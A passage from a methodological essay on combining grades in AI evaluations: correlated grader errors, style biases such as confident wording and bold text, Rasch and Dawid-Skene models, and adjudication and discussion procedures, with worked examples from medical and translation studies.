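The formula matches the published values to within rounding, as it must, because both published columns come from the same variance estimates. The 0.902 for accuracy follows from the 0.647 alone, without the individual grades. The formula is useful for planning because a small pilot gives a rough idea of how many graders each question needs. Two graders would have been enough for the checklists here, but empathy needed more than the five that Yu and colleagues had.

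Yu and colleagues reasonably cite the five-grader figures as support for the reliability of the averaged grades, but the rise from 0.647 to 0.902 is not separate evidence that the grades were accurate. If all five clinicians had believed the same outdated advice about a drug, they would have marked down the same good answers, and the ICC would have risen just as much. The study's written standards are better evidence of validity. They listed what a good answer to each question should contain according to current clinical guidelines.

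The majority vote on safety probably changed few verdicts. The clinicians' kappa was 0.854, and the majority labeled 30 of the 252 answers unsafe. If each clinician also labeled about that many answers unsafe, any two of them agreed on about 97% of the answers.

### When graders make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on graders making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each grader's error has variance *s*², and that any two graders' errors have a correlation of *r* across outputs. The sum of *k* errors then has variance *ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*², where the second term comes from the correlations between pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

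**Variance of the mean = s² [1 + (k − 1)r] / k**

If the graders' errors are independent, their correlation *r* is 0 and the variance of the average grade is *s*²/*k*, which shrinks towards zero as the number of graders *k* grows. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance never falls below *rs*². Averaging *k* correlated graders reduces the variance only as much as averaging *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] independent ones, and this number approaches 1/*r* as *k* grows.

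| Number of graders | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from five graders to a hundred adds the equivalent of one independent grader.

Agreement statistics can't reveal *r*, because an error that all graders share looks like a real difference between outputs. Suppose a tenth of the variance in one clinician's accuracy grades in the kidney study came from mistakes that all five made on the same answers. The ICC for the average would still be 0.902, but true quality would account for only 76% of the variance in the averaged grades. Averaging over an unlimited number of such clinicians would raise that share to only 85%.

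Measuring *r* requires knowing the right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges on three sets of 1,000 items, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. In the main set, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

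People did better on the same items. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates how independent people are. If most of the 100 people made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer, so the measure can't detect the most widely shared errors. The estimate also uses labels drawn at random from the pool rather than following particular people. Graders with the same training may well share more mistakes.

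Correlated votes also make results look more certain than they are. For ten AI judges whose errors had a correlation of about 0.21, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that treating the votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. A correct confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. The same problem occurs when an organiser enters ten people's votes on 100 outputs into a significance test as 1,000 separate observations. Treating each output as one observation avoids this.

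Reducing the correlation between graders can help more than adding graders. Kohli's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Lowering the correlation to 0.20 would raise that to about 3.5, whereas adding any number of similar judges would raise it to at most 2.6. For human graders, reducing the correlation might mean recruiting from different hospitals instead of hiring five colleagues from one. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help in grading AI outputs.

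### Confident wording, length and bold text

Shared bias is the extreme case, and an experiment on confident wording shows that it can badly mislead a vote. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed AI models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for factual errors, with four grades per answer, and the researchers took the most common verdict. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

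| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The styles rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most.

The researchers sampled about 300 answers across five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language, so each percentage is based on roughly 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance, and it was much smaller for cautious answers.

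Some of the undercount may come from the voting itself. Checking a fact takes effort, and a vote tends to drop errors that fewer than half the graders notice. If each crowdworker noticed 30% of the errors, a majority of three would record only 22% of them, as would four crowdworkers with ties counting half. Voting would lower the error count for every style, while the confident tone explains why the authoritative answers gained most.

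The graders' level of agreement showed little sign of their bias. In a related experiment with the same kind of crowdworkers, Hosking and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors, which they describe as good. The AI models were from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. But the bias is in the readers, and newer models' rarer and subtler mistakes may be even easier to miss.

Newer evidence on presentation comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its operators warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that longer or more confident answers may win votes even when the information is no better. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes. After controlling for the model and other style features, they found that an answer with one standard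 deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, or about a 53% chance instead of 50% if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Length had a slightly smaller association with winning, and varied vocabulary had a larger one.

These advantages are small, but they affected the ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone dropped one Mistral model from third to 24th. Collecting more votes would only have measured the voters' preference for bold text more precisely, without showing which ranking was right.

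That preference isn't necessarily a bias. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and better models may format more. Adjusting for formatting also didn't bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't depend on votes, as it should have if the preference were pure bias. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, the ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The change from adjusting for formatting was well within chance. Those tests also measure something different from what voters want, so this comparison can't settle whether the preference is a bias.

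An experiment that varied only the formatting would be more informative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a human test of pairs designed to differ in style. Two graders chose the more heavily formatted answer in 57% of 60 verdicts. The 95% interval is roughly 44% to 69%, which is compatible with either no preference or a large one.

For now, it seems best to publish the ranking both with and without the adjustment, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. Arena.ai, a similar large voting site, has shown adjusted ratings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Adjusted ratings suit readers who want to know which model gives better information, but someone choosing a chatbot that customers will like may prefer the unadjusted ones.

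### Correcting for strict graders

Averaging treats everyone's grades alike, but an organiser can often do better by estimating how each person grades. Strictness is the easiest trait to correct for. Suppose grader A gives model X's outputs an average of 4.0 and grader B gives model Y's outputs an average of 3.5. Both also graded the same 40 other outputs, where A averaged 4.2 and B averaged 3.2, so B is about a point stricter. On A's scale, model Y's average would be about 4.5, so Y probably did better than X.

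The many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, does this for all graders at once. It uses odds instead of points, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equally large. In the form given in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the odds of a grade of *c* + 1 rather than *c* follow

**log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ**

Here θ is the quality of the output, ρ is the grader's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to get from grade *c* to the next one. Software finds the values that best fit all the grades together. If a lenient grader would give a 4 in 73% of cases to an output on the border between a 3 and a 4, a grader whose severity is higher by 1 would give it a 4 in 50% of cases.

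The calculation requires overlap between graders. If no shared outputs linked A and B, either directly or through other graders, nobody could tell whether B was strict or had received worse work.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a version of this model to older grades OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen graders had scored summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and people, on four seven-point scales. This version also estimated how each grader used the scale, which identifies graders who avoid its ends. One grader was severe and also tended to stay near the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After adjustment for differences between graders, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

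Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading, but they also call their work a proof of concept. The second description seems better, because they fitted the model separately to each source's summaries. Separate fits don't automatically share a common scale, so part of the change in ranking could come from the method.

Severity adjustment can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares. If every grader is too generous to confident answers, those answers get a higher θ. A single severity value also can't correct for a grader who is strict only about one model's work.

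### Weighting graders by their estimated accuracy

The classic method for combining yes-or-no verdicts and other categorical grades is Dawid and Skene's. It estimates the right answers and the graders' accuracy together, without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

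A simplified example shows how this is possible. Three graders mark 100 answers as correct or wrong. Correct and wrong answers are equally common, and each grader is equally accurate on both. The graders' verdicts fall into four patterns:

| Pattern | Answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 11 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 21 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 |

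1. Start with the majority verdicts. A matches them on 89 answers, and B and C on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 89%, 79% and 79%.
2. Use these estimates to work out how likely each verdict is to be right. When A stands alone, the odds in A's favour are (0.89 / 0.11) × (0.21 / 0.79)² = 0.57, a probability of 36%. B and C still win, but only narrowly.
3. Estimate each grader's accuracy again, using these probabilities in place of the majority verdicts. A is now at 88%, and B and C have dropped to 75%.
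4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. The chance that A is right when alone rises from 36% to 46%, then 50%, then 53%. It finally settles at 78%, with A's accuracy at 95% and that of B and C at 70%.

The final estimates match A's grade, not the majority's, on the 11 answers where B and C both disagreed with A. A agrees with each of the others on 68 answers, but B and C agree with each other on only 58, not far above the 50 expected by chance. This suggests that B and C are less accurate than A, so when they outvote A, they have probably made the same mistake by chance.

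The full model drops the simplifying assumptions and gives each grader a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each verdict for each true category (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). It can therefore account for a grader who rarely flags a good answer but misses many bad ones.

The Dawid-Skene method works well in simulations that satisfy its assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes one with twelve graders, two of whom tended to give wrong answers on purpose. With three graders per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the right labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2%. Without those two graders, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. An organiser with a small team of conscientious experts can expect the smaller gain at best.

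Dawid-Skene assumes that graders make mistakes independently once the true category is fixed, but real graders can violate this assumption. Suppose B and C both trust confident wording, while A looks up the facts. B and C will often agree with each other against A, so the calculation will lower its estimate of A's accuracy and give the least weight to the only grader who checked. Kohli found a mild case of this failure with the nine AI judges. On the main set of items, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracy barely helped, raising the figure to 72.2%.

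Outputs with known answers are still worth including. With only two graders, the verdicts alone give one rate of agreement, which can't show who is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) therefore used 400 human-labelled examples as a starting point for estimating the accuracy of two AI labellers. Known answers can also reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes. If an organiser plants 50 confidently worded false claims and the majority catches only five, the graders need better instructions or more time to check facts, and combining their votes differently won't help.

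## Reaching a single grade by discussion or adjudication

Averaging and voting combine grades without using the reasons behind them. If one grader notices that a chatbot has doubled a drug dose and two others miss it, a majority vote discards the only correct grade. In a discussion, the grader who noticed the error can point it out to the others.

Graders usually start by grading independently. A rule then identifies the outputs on which they differ too much, and they discuss those outputs and may change their grades. If they still disagree, another grader decides, which is called adjudication. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, used this procedure where two graders labelled each item, and a senior researcher settled the disagreements they could not resolve. Where three graders labelled each item, the majority decided, and the senior researcher ruled only on the 152 of 3,600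 items where all three differed. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training AI models, recommends giving deadlocks to a neutral expert so that the grade isn't decided by "whoever argues longer".

### Which disagreements get a second look

In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) tested three chatbots on 100 textbook cases. Two specialists scored each answer from 1 to 6 on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety, without knowing which chatbot had written it. They discussed any gap of two or more points on a single scale, and any disagreement about whether the diagnosis was right or the answer contained a clearly unsafe recommendation. If they could not agree, a third specialist set the grade.

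In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) had six AI models diagnose 30 cases in English and in Polish. Two physicians scored each of the 360 answers out of 24 and gave different totals to 125 of them. The researchers sent only the 18 answers with the largest gaps, from 3 to 8 points, to a third physician, whose score replaced the average of the first two. The other 107 answers kept the average. They describe no discussion step.

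The 18 answers were the 5% with the largest gaps between the two physicians' scores. Reviewing a fixed percentage makes the third grader's workload predictable, but it can leave large disagreements unreviewed. If the two physicians had been less consistent, some scores four or five points apart might have been averaged instead. The laboratory study used a fixed gap as the cutoff for review, so the workload grows with the disagreement.

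Comparing total scores also flags different disagreements than comparing each scale separately. If one physician in the English-Polish study gave two points more for the diagnosis and two fewer for the choice of tests, the totals would match and nobody would review the scores. The laboratory rule would flag that case, but it would not flag a specialist who was one point stricter on all four scales, even though the total would be four points lower.

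Some disagreements deserve review even when they affect few points. In the English-Polish study, the decision on whether the patient needed hospital care counted for only one of the 24 points, so a disagreement on that question alone could not send an answer to the third physician. This did little harm because the two physicians' kappa of 0.980 on the question implies that they disagreed on at most about four answers. With less consistent graders, many such disagreements could have gone unreviewed.

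The laboratory study seems right to give safety special treatment, since a few disputed answers could have changed its safety results. In the final count, the three chatbots made a clearly unsafe recommendation in 2, 4 and 5 of their 100 answers. The specialists' kappa on this question was 0.78. If each specialist flagged about 11 answers, the final total, they disagreed on about five, which could have reordered the chatbots if resolved differently. Organisers should therefore publish how many grades discussion changed, and in whose favour.

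In the English-Polish study, adjudication could not have produced the main result. The model Qwen2.5 scored 6.73 points higher in English than in Polish. If all 18 adjudicated answers came from Qwen2.5, and the third physician's score always fell between the first two and widened the language gap as much as possible, each score would have moved by at most 4 points. With 30 answers per language, the gap would then have grown by at most 18 × 4 / 30 = 2.4 points.

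### Whether to replace the first grades

When two grades are far apart, replacing them with a third can make the result less accurate. Suppose that the two graders' errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The error of their average grade depends on the sum of their errors, and the gap between their grades depends on the difference. Under these assumptions the sum and the difference are independent, so the average is just as accurate when the gap is 8 points as when it is 0. A replacement grade from an equally good grader has twice the error variance of that average. Averaging all three grades would give a lower error variance than either.

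A third opinion is more useful if one grader has made a large mistake, such as overlooking a paragraph. If an answer deserves 18 and the physicians give it 18 and 10, the average is 14, and a third physician's 17 is much closer. The median of all three grades is also 17, and using it protects against a large mistake without letting the third grader alone decide the grade. Replacing the first two grades with the third makes more sense when the third grader is clearly better than the first two. The third physician in the English-Polish study had more than ten years of experience, which may have justified replacement.

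For yes-or-no verdicts, using a third grader only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three graders on every output, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If each grader is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the first two graders disagree on 18% of outputs, so this method matches the accuracy of three graders with an average of 2.18 grades per output. The match holds only if the third grader judges without seeing the first two verdicts.

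When there are more than two categories, two graders can disagree and both be wrong. In *Peerify* (2026), a person settled disagreements between two AI graders that had checked claims from peer reviews. The person did not know which AI had given which label, and the labels appeared in random order. In roughly one disagreement in ten, neither label was right and the person supplied another. A form that only allowed a choice between the two labels would have recorded a wrong label in each of these cases.

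### What discussion can add

The clearest examples of grading errors that discussion can correct come from medical images. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) wanted an accurate answer key for an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Krause and colleagues call this adjudication, although no fourth grader took part.

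Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, about 6%, and made it more severe on 97 of them. Before discussion, individual specialists had identified 74% to 82% of the cases that the panel finally judged moderate or worse. Their majority vote had identified 88%, and discussion added the remaining 12%.

Many of the errors in such grading are oversights that graders can check and correct once someone points to the spot. Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately, and a retina specialist examined 193 cases where their majority differed from the panel's final grade. The specialist attributed 69 of these to missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and 39 to disagreements over artifacts, such as specks of dust that resemble disease.

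Through discussion, the specialists also found that they were not all using the same rules. To assess swelling near the centre of the retina, the protocol required them to count fatty deposits within one optic-disc diameter of the centre, but some had counted deposits within two. Averaging their grades would have mixed the two definitions without anyone noticing. The specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades where the standard definitions were vague.

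A clearer rule can improve grades beyond the case under discussion. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people judged a disputed case alone and then discussed it to write a guideline for similar cases, not to grade that one. This approach suits a large AI evaluation because graders can apply the guideline to thousands of outputs they never discuss. The guideline could even correct errors that everyone had agreed on.

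The 12% gain in the retinal study doesn't prove that discussion improved accuracy, because Krause and colleagues measured it against the panel's own final grade. If one forceful specialist had persuaded the others that disease was present, the measured gain would have been the same.

The AI system's results provide some indirect evidence that the discussed grades were better. The system learned from grades that nobody had discussed, and sharper images should have helped it to spot tiny lesions. As the images became sharper, the chance that it ranked a diseased photograph above a healthy one rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the discussed grades, but by only about 0.01 against the majority grades. This is probably because the discussed grades recorded real lesions that the majority had missed. The test isn't fully independent, since Krause and colleagues had used other discussed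 grades to choose the system's settings.

### How discussion can produce agreement without accuracy

Graders can also come to agree for bad reasons. A junior doctor may give way to a consultant, the first person to speak may set the range that everyone else considers, and a lone dissenter may get tired of arguing. All of these make the final grades look more consistent.

People are easily anchored by existing labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled quotations in a task with no single right answer. All five agreed fully in 8% of cases without help, and in 38% when GPT-4's suggested labels were already highlighted. Many people probably just left the highlights in place, though the suggestions may have drawn attention to something useful.

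*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a procedure that seems especially open to this problem. Two of its authors rechecked the labels in tests of how well AI models detect invented content. They made their first judgments separately, but each had already seen the original label and two AI models' answers and reasoning. They then discussed their differences, and if one adopted the other's view, that counted as consensus. If they still disagreed, the majority of five labels decided, and two of the five came from the AI models under test. A model's answer could therefore affect its own grade both by influencing the human judgments and by counting as one of the five labels.

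Research on grant panels offers more evidence about discussion among experts. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels that closely imitated those of the US National Institutes of Health. In total, 42 experienced scientists assessed 25 real applications. Before the meeting, three panel members scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. At the meeting, these three announced their scores, the panel discussed the application, and the three announced their final scores. The other members then scored it privately, but they were expected to stay within the range of the three announced scores or tell the panel that they had not.

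Discussion reduced the average gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores from about 1.9 points to 0.9, but different panels agreed less with one another afterward than before. One application started with scores of 1, 5 and 3 and ended with 2, 3 and 3. The scientist who moved from 5 to 3 cited the strengths that a colleague had listed and admitted being too harsh. The change in scores would look the same whether the scientist was responding sensibly to new information or giving in to social pressure.

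Other studies of grant review also found little benefit from discussion. Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied research fellowship proposals that two committee members scored in detail before the meeting and the whole committee scored after discussion. The discussion and the extra scores did not improve fairness or effectiveness. In an experiment that Pier and colleagues describe, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, which assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the assessments more reliable. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, report research in which discussion almost never raised an application from an initial "no award" or "possible award" to "award".

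Discussion sometimes changes the scores very little. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found that the independent scores for a European fellowship scheme were already close to the scores agreed at consensus meetings.

In a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), reported in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, grant reviewers tended to view discussion favourably because it clarified differences of opinion, though some complained of an uneven focus and of members who barely took part.

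Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, suggests that reviewers who expect to defend their judgments in front of colleagues may read more carefully. If so, the prospect of a discussion improves the scores they bring to it, and comparing scores from before and after the meeting would miss this benefit. Oxley calls the analysis exploratory. To test the idea properly, researchers would tell a random half of the graders that they will have to explain their grades, then compare the two halves' accuracy on outputs with known answers.

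These results probably understate how much discussion can improve factual grading. Graders can look up whether a chatbot gave the right dose, but a grant score is partly a forecast of whether a project will succeed, which discussion can't settle. Still, agreement reached in a meeting isn't evidence of quality, because graders who talk until they agree will always show 100% agreement. Any kappa or ICC should therefore be calculated from the grades they gave before the discussion.

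### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-20th century, is designed to let graders share reasons without putting pressure on one another. As Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, experts give their estimates and reasons in a questionnaire, without dealing with each other directly. A facilitator summarises the replies, removes irrelevant material and sends the summary to everyone. The experts then reconsider, and the rounds continue until they all agree or reach a fixed limit.

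Graders reply anonymously and see the summary only after everyone has answered, so they don't know which comment came from the most senior expert, and no one's first answer is influenced by another's. But a summary can still create pressure to conform. Suppose three graders score an answer 5, 5 and 2 out of 6. If the facilitator reports only the median of 5, the third grader has a reason to raise their score but has learned nothing about the answer. If the facilitator also passes on the third grader's comment that the answer recommends a drug unsafe in kidney failure, the other two can check that claim.

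The method gives the facilitator a lot of power, since one who doesn't recognise the importance of the kidney comment may cut it. Graders also can't question each other to clear up a misunderstanding. For AI evaluations, a fixed limit of two or three rounds seems better than waiting for unanimity, which favours whoever refuses to change their grade. Guthrie and colleagues mention a proposal to use Delphi for grant panels with widely differing opinions and little scientific evidence. Disputes over AI outputs are often simpler, and an anonymous exchange of reasons may be enough.

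### Anonymous discussion with known answers

Schaekermann and colleagues tested an exchange of this kind on crowdworkers, with anonymity but without a facilitator to filter the comments. In one task, people decided whether a sentence stated a particular fact, such as that a person had lived in a certain place. Official guidelines determined the right answer for 25 of the sentences, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. (They also ran a task on sarcasm, which had no such answers.)

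People first answered alone. The system then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their answers over two rounds of text chat, using invented names. Each person then privately chose a final answer or marked the case "irresolvable". The discussion condition had 316 people. Another 26 saw how the others had answered but had no discussion, and 24 only reconsidered their own answers.

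Answers given after discussion were significantly more accurate than the first answers and the answers in both comparison groups. The researchers detected no improvement from reconsidering alone or from seeing that others disagreed. This is the best evidence here that discussion improves accuracy, and it suggests that hearing other people's reasons matters more than knowing how they voted.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The comparison groups were small, and the researchers excluded final answers of "irresolvable", an option unavailable in the first round. If people chose it mainly for sentences they would have got wrong, excluding those answers made discussion look more effective than it was. The researchers also promised 50 cents for each disputed case on which the whole group gave the right answer, which rewarded unanimity as well as accuracy.

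Schaekermann and colleagues argue that their design discouraged people from blindly following the majority. In 136 groups, two people disagreed with a third, and about half of these groups settled on the majority's answer. The rest include groups that never agreed, so the lone dissenter persuaded the other two in fewer than half of the groups.

Groups that agreed were more likely to be right if they attributed the dispute to missing context in the sentence, and less likely if they thought the case needed expertise they lacked. This finding rests on small numbers, but it fits the retinal study. Discussion helps when one grader can point to the evidence and the others can recognise it, so graders who don't know enough medicine to check a dose are unlikely to settle on the right one by talking.

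### A second pass over AI translations

A grader can also benefit from a colleague's work without talking to them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark every error in a set of translations, nearly all by AI systems, and label each error by type and severity. These marks determine a translation's score. Three translators marked each document independently. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Separately, some translators reviewed marks from an automatic system. They could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them where the existing marks came from.

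The table gives the results as percentages of the original number of marks, first for Chinese-to-English translations and then for English-to-German ones.

| Marks under review | Kept unchanged | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 81% / 83% | 11% / 10% | 30% / 41% |
| Another translator's | 62% / 67% | 25% / 21% | 59% / 55% |
| An automatic system's | 48% / 48% | 29% / 25% | 174% / 202% |

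Translators added far more marks than they deleted, even when reviewing their own work. As in the retinal study, graders seem to have erred in the first pass mainly by overlooking things.

To test whether the second pass improved the grades, Riley and colleagues compared pairs of translators who had not seen each other's marks, so copying or social pressure could not explain any increase in agreement. In each pair, one translator had reviewed their own marks and the other had reviewed a third translator's. From the first pass to the second, agreement on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal, rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57% to 65% for English to German.

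This is good evidence that two passes are more reliable than one, but Riley and colleagues did not compare reviewing a colleague's marks with averaging two independent scores. A reviewed set of marks combines two people's work, and an average would also agree better with a third person's score than a single score would. Replacing one translator's first marks with their review of somebody else's raised agreement by about 3 percentage points on average, while a review of their own raised it by about 2. Much of the benefit may therefore come from looking twice. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people who revised their own answers also agreed more closely the second time and became more accurate. On one task, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.685 to 0.731.

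Riley and colleagues also measured how often translators accepted false error marks. They planted false marks, all labelled "major", in places where none of the first three translators had marked anything. Reviewers left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79% of the false marks. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14%, respectively. An organiser who wants graders to build on each other's work can plant a few false marks in the same way to find out who accepts them.

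### Errors that no disagreement reveals

A rule that flags disagreements can't find an error that every grader missed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows how common such errors can be in long chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. Where at least two people had checked a section that made factual claims, they disagreed in 402 cases and in only six agreed that the section contained an error.

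Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors, which added 389 suspect sections. Another 35 came from answers in which the researchers had tried to induce an error but nobody had found one. With the 402 disputed sections and eight others, this made 834 sections for adjudication. Medical experts judged that about 700 of them contained errors. Even if all 402 disputed sections had errors, at least 300 sections with errors would not have been flagged by disagreement between graders. (Some of these had only one grader.) A separate group of professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, judged that about 630 sections contained errors, which still leaves at least 220 that disagreement would have missed.

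The adjudicators' verdicts were not very repeatable either. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 92 (81%), but they called nearly everything an error, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. At least one expert found no error in 24 sections, but both found none in only two of them. The fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the 203 sections that two of them judged.

Some of the confirmed errors may reflect what the adjudicators expected to find, because they saw only sections already suspected of containing errors and, after a first look, read comments describing the supposed errors. Cecil and Freedman limited anchoring by having them record a judgment before reading the comments, but a person who finds errors in section after section may start to see errors that aren't there.

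An organiser can address both weaknesses by sending adjudicators a random sample of outputs that the first graders agreed were fine, mixed in with the disputed ones without marking which are which. The organiser can use the sample to estimate how many errors the first graders all missed. Mixing the outputs also makes it harder for adjudicators to assume that an output is bad because it reached them. If a second adjudicator independently judges some of the same outputs, the organiser can see how much the final grade depends on who gave it.

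## What agreement figures show about whether these methods work

Evaluators often cite a high kappa or intraclass correlation (ICC) as evidence that their grading was sound. Some also draw conclusions from grader agreement that don't hold as a general rule. Agreement after a discussion doesn't always mean that the discussion worked, and graders who agree closely can still be biased. A consensus among many experts might change with different experts, and a comparison doesn't necessarily fail because its graders agree only moderately.

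### Agreement before and after discussion

Suppose two graders mark 100 medical answers as safe or unsafe, using each verdict about equally often. They agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.60. They then discuss the other 20 and settle 18 of them, which raises agreement to 98% and kappa to 0.96. The second kappa would be the same whether they settled those 18 by checking the literature or the junior grader gave way every time, so only the first measures how much a verdict depends on who gives it.

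Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, calculated agreement at the right stage, using the grades two orthopaedic surgeons gave before they discussed their differences. The surgeons separately graded 240 ChatGPT answers to 80 invented cases, each given with three prompts that told it to address a patient, a general physician or a specialist. Kappa was 0.82 for how urgent the answer made the case sound and 0.79 for "under-triage", meaning a failure to recommend urgent care to someone who needed it. The ICC for the total score was 0.87.

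Readers can also use a kappa from before the discussion to estimate how much of the result depended on the discussion. The surgeons' final count was 19 under-triaged answers out of 72 about urgent cases. If each surgeon had initially flagged about 19 answers, a kappa of 0.79 means they disagreed on about six. Depending on how they settled those six, the count could have been from 16 to 22, so the finding that roughly a quarter of the answers were unsafe is fairly secure.

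The comparison between prompts is more fragile. ChatGPT under-triaged 10 of 24 urgent cases when addressing patients and 3 of 24 when addressing specialists (*p* = 0.049). If the surgeons had judged one fewer of the patient answers to be under-triage, the *p* value would have been 0.09. Even with a kappa near 0.8, the surgeons' discussion could have determined whether the difference was statistically significant.

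### Close agreement with a shared bias

The earlier five-point example had a variance of 1 for true quality, 0.25 for grader bias and 0.64 for noise. Suppose that every grader also likes long answers and adds 0.8 points for each standard deviation of extra length, although length has nothing to do with quality. All the graders add the same bonus to the same answers, so it looks like a real difference between outputs. It adds 0.8² = 0.64 to that variance, and the ICC for one grader rises from 0.53 to

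**(1 + 0.64) / (1 + 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.64) = 0.65**

| | No length bonus | Every grader rewards length |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, one grader | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| ICC, average of four graders | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of the four-grader average with true quality | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The graders agree more closely, but their average reflects quality less accurately. An AI model whose answers were one standard deviation longer than its rival's would gain 0.8 points even if its answers were no better. If the organiser persuaded the graders to ignore length, the grades would become more accurate, but the ICC would fall.

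A shared bias doesn't always raise the ICC. If longer answers tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.4 between length and quality, the bonus for length would hide some of the differences in quality. The ICC for one grader would then stay at exactly 0.53, so the organiser couldn't detect this bias from a change in agreement.

Graders can agree on a score that largely misses a serious fault, as a study of informed-consent texts shows. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, compared two consent texts for each of 70 rheumatology patients, one written by DeepSeek-V4-pro and one by a physician. Three rheumatologists scored all 140 texts without knowing the source. The median total score was 60 for the AI texts and 50 for the physicians' texts.

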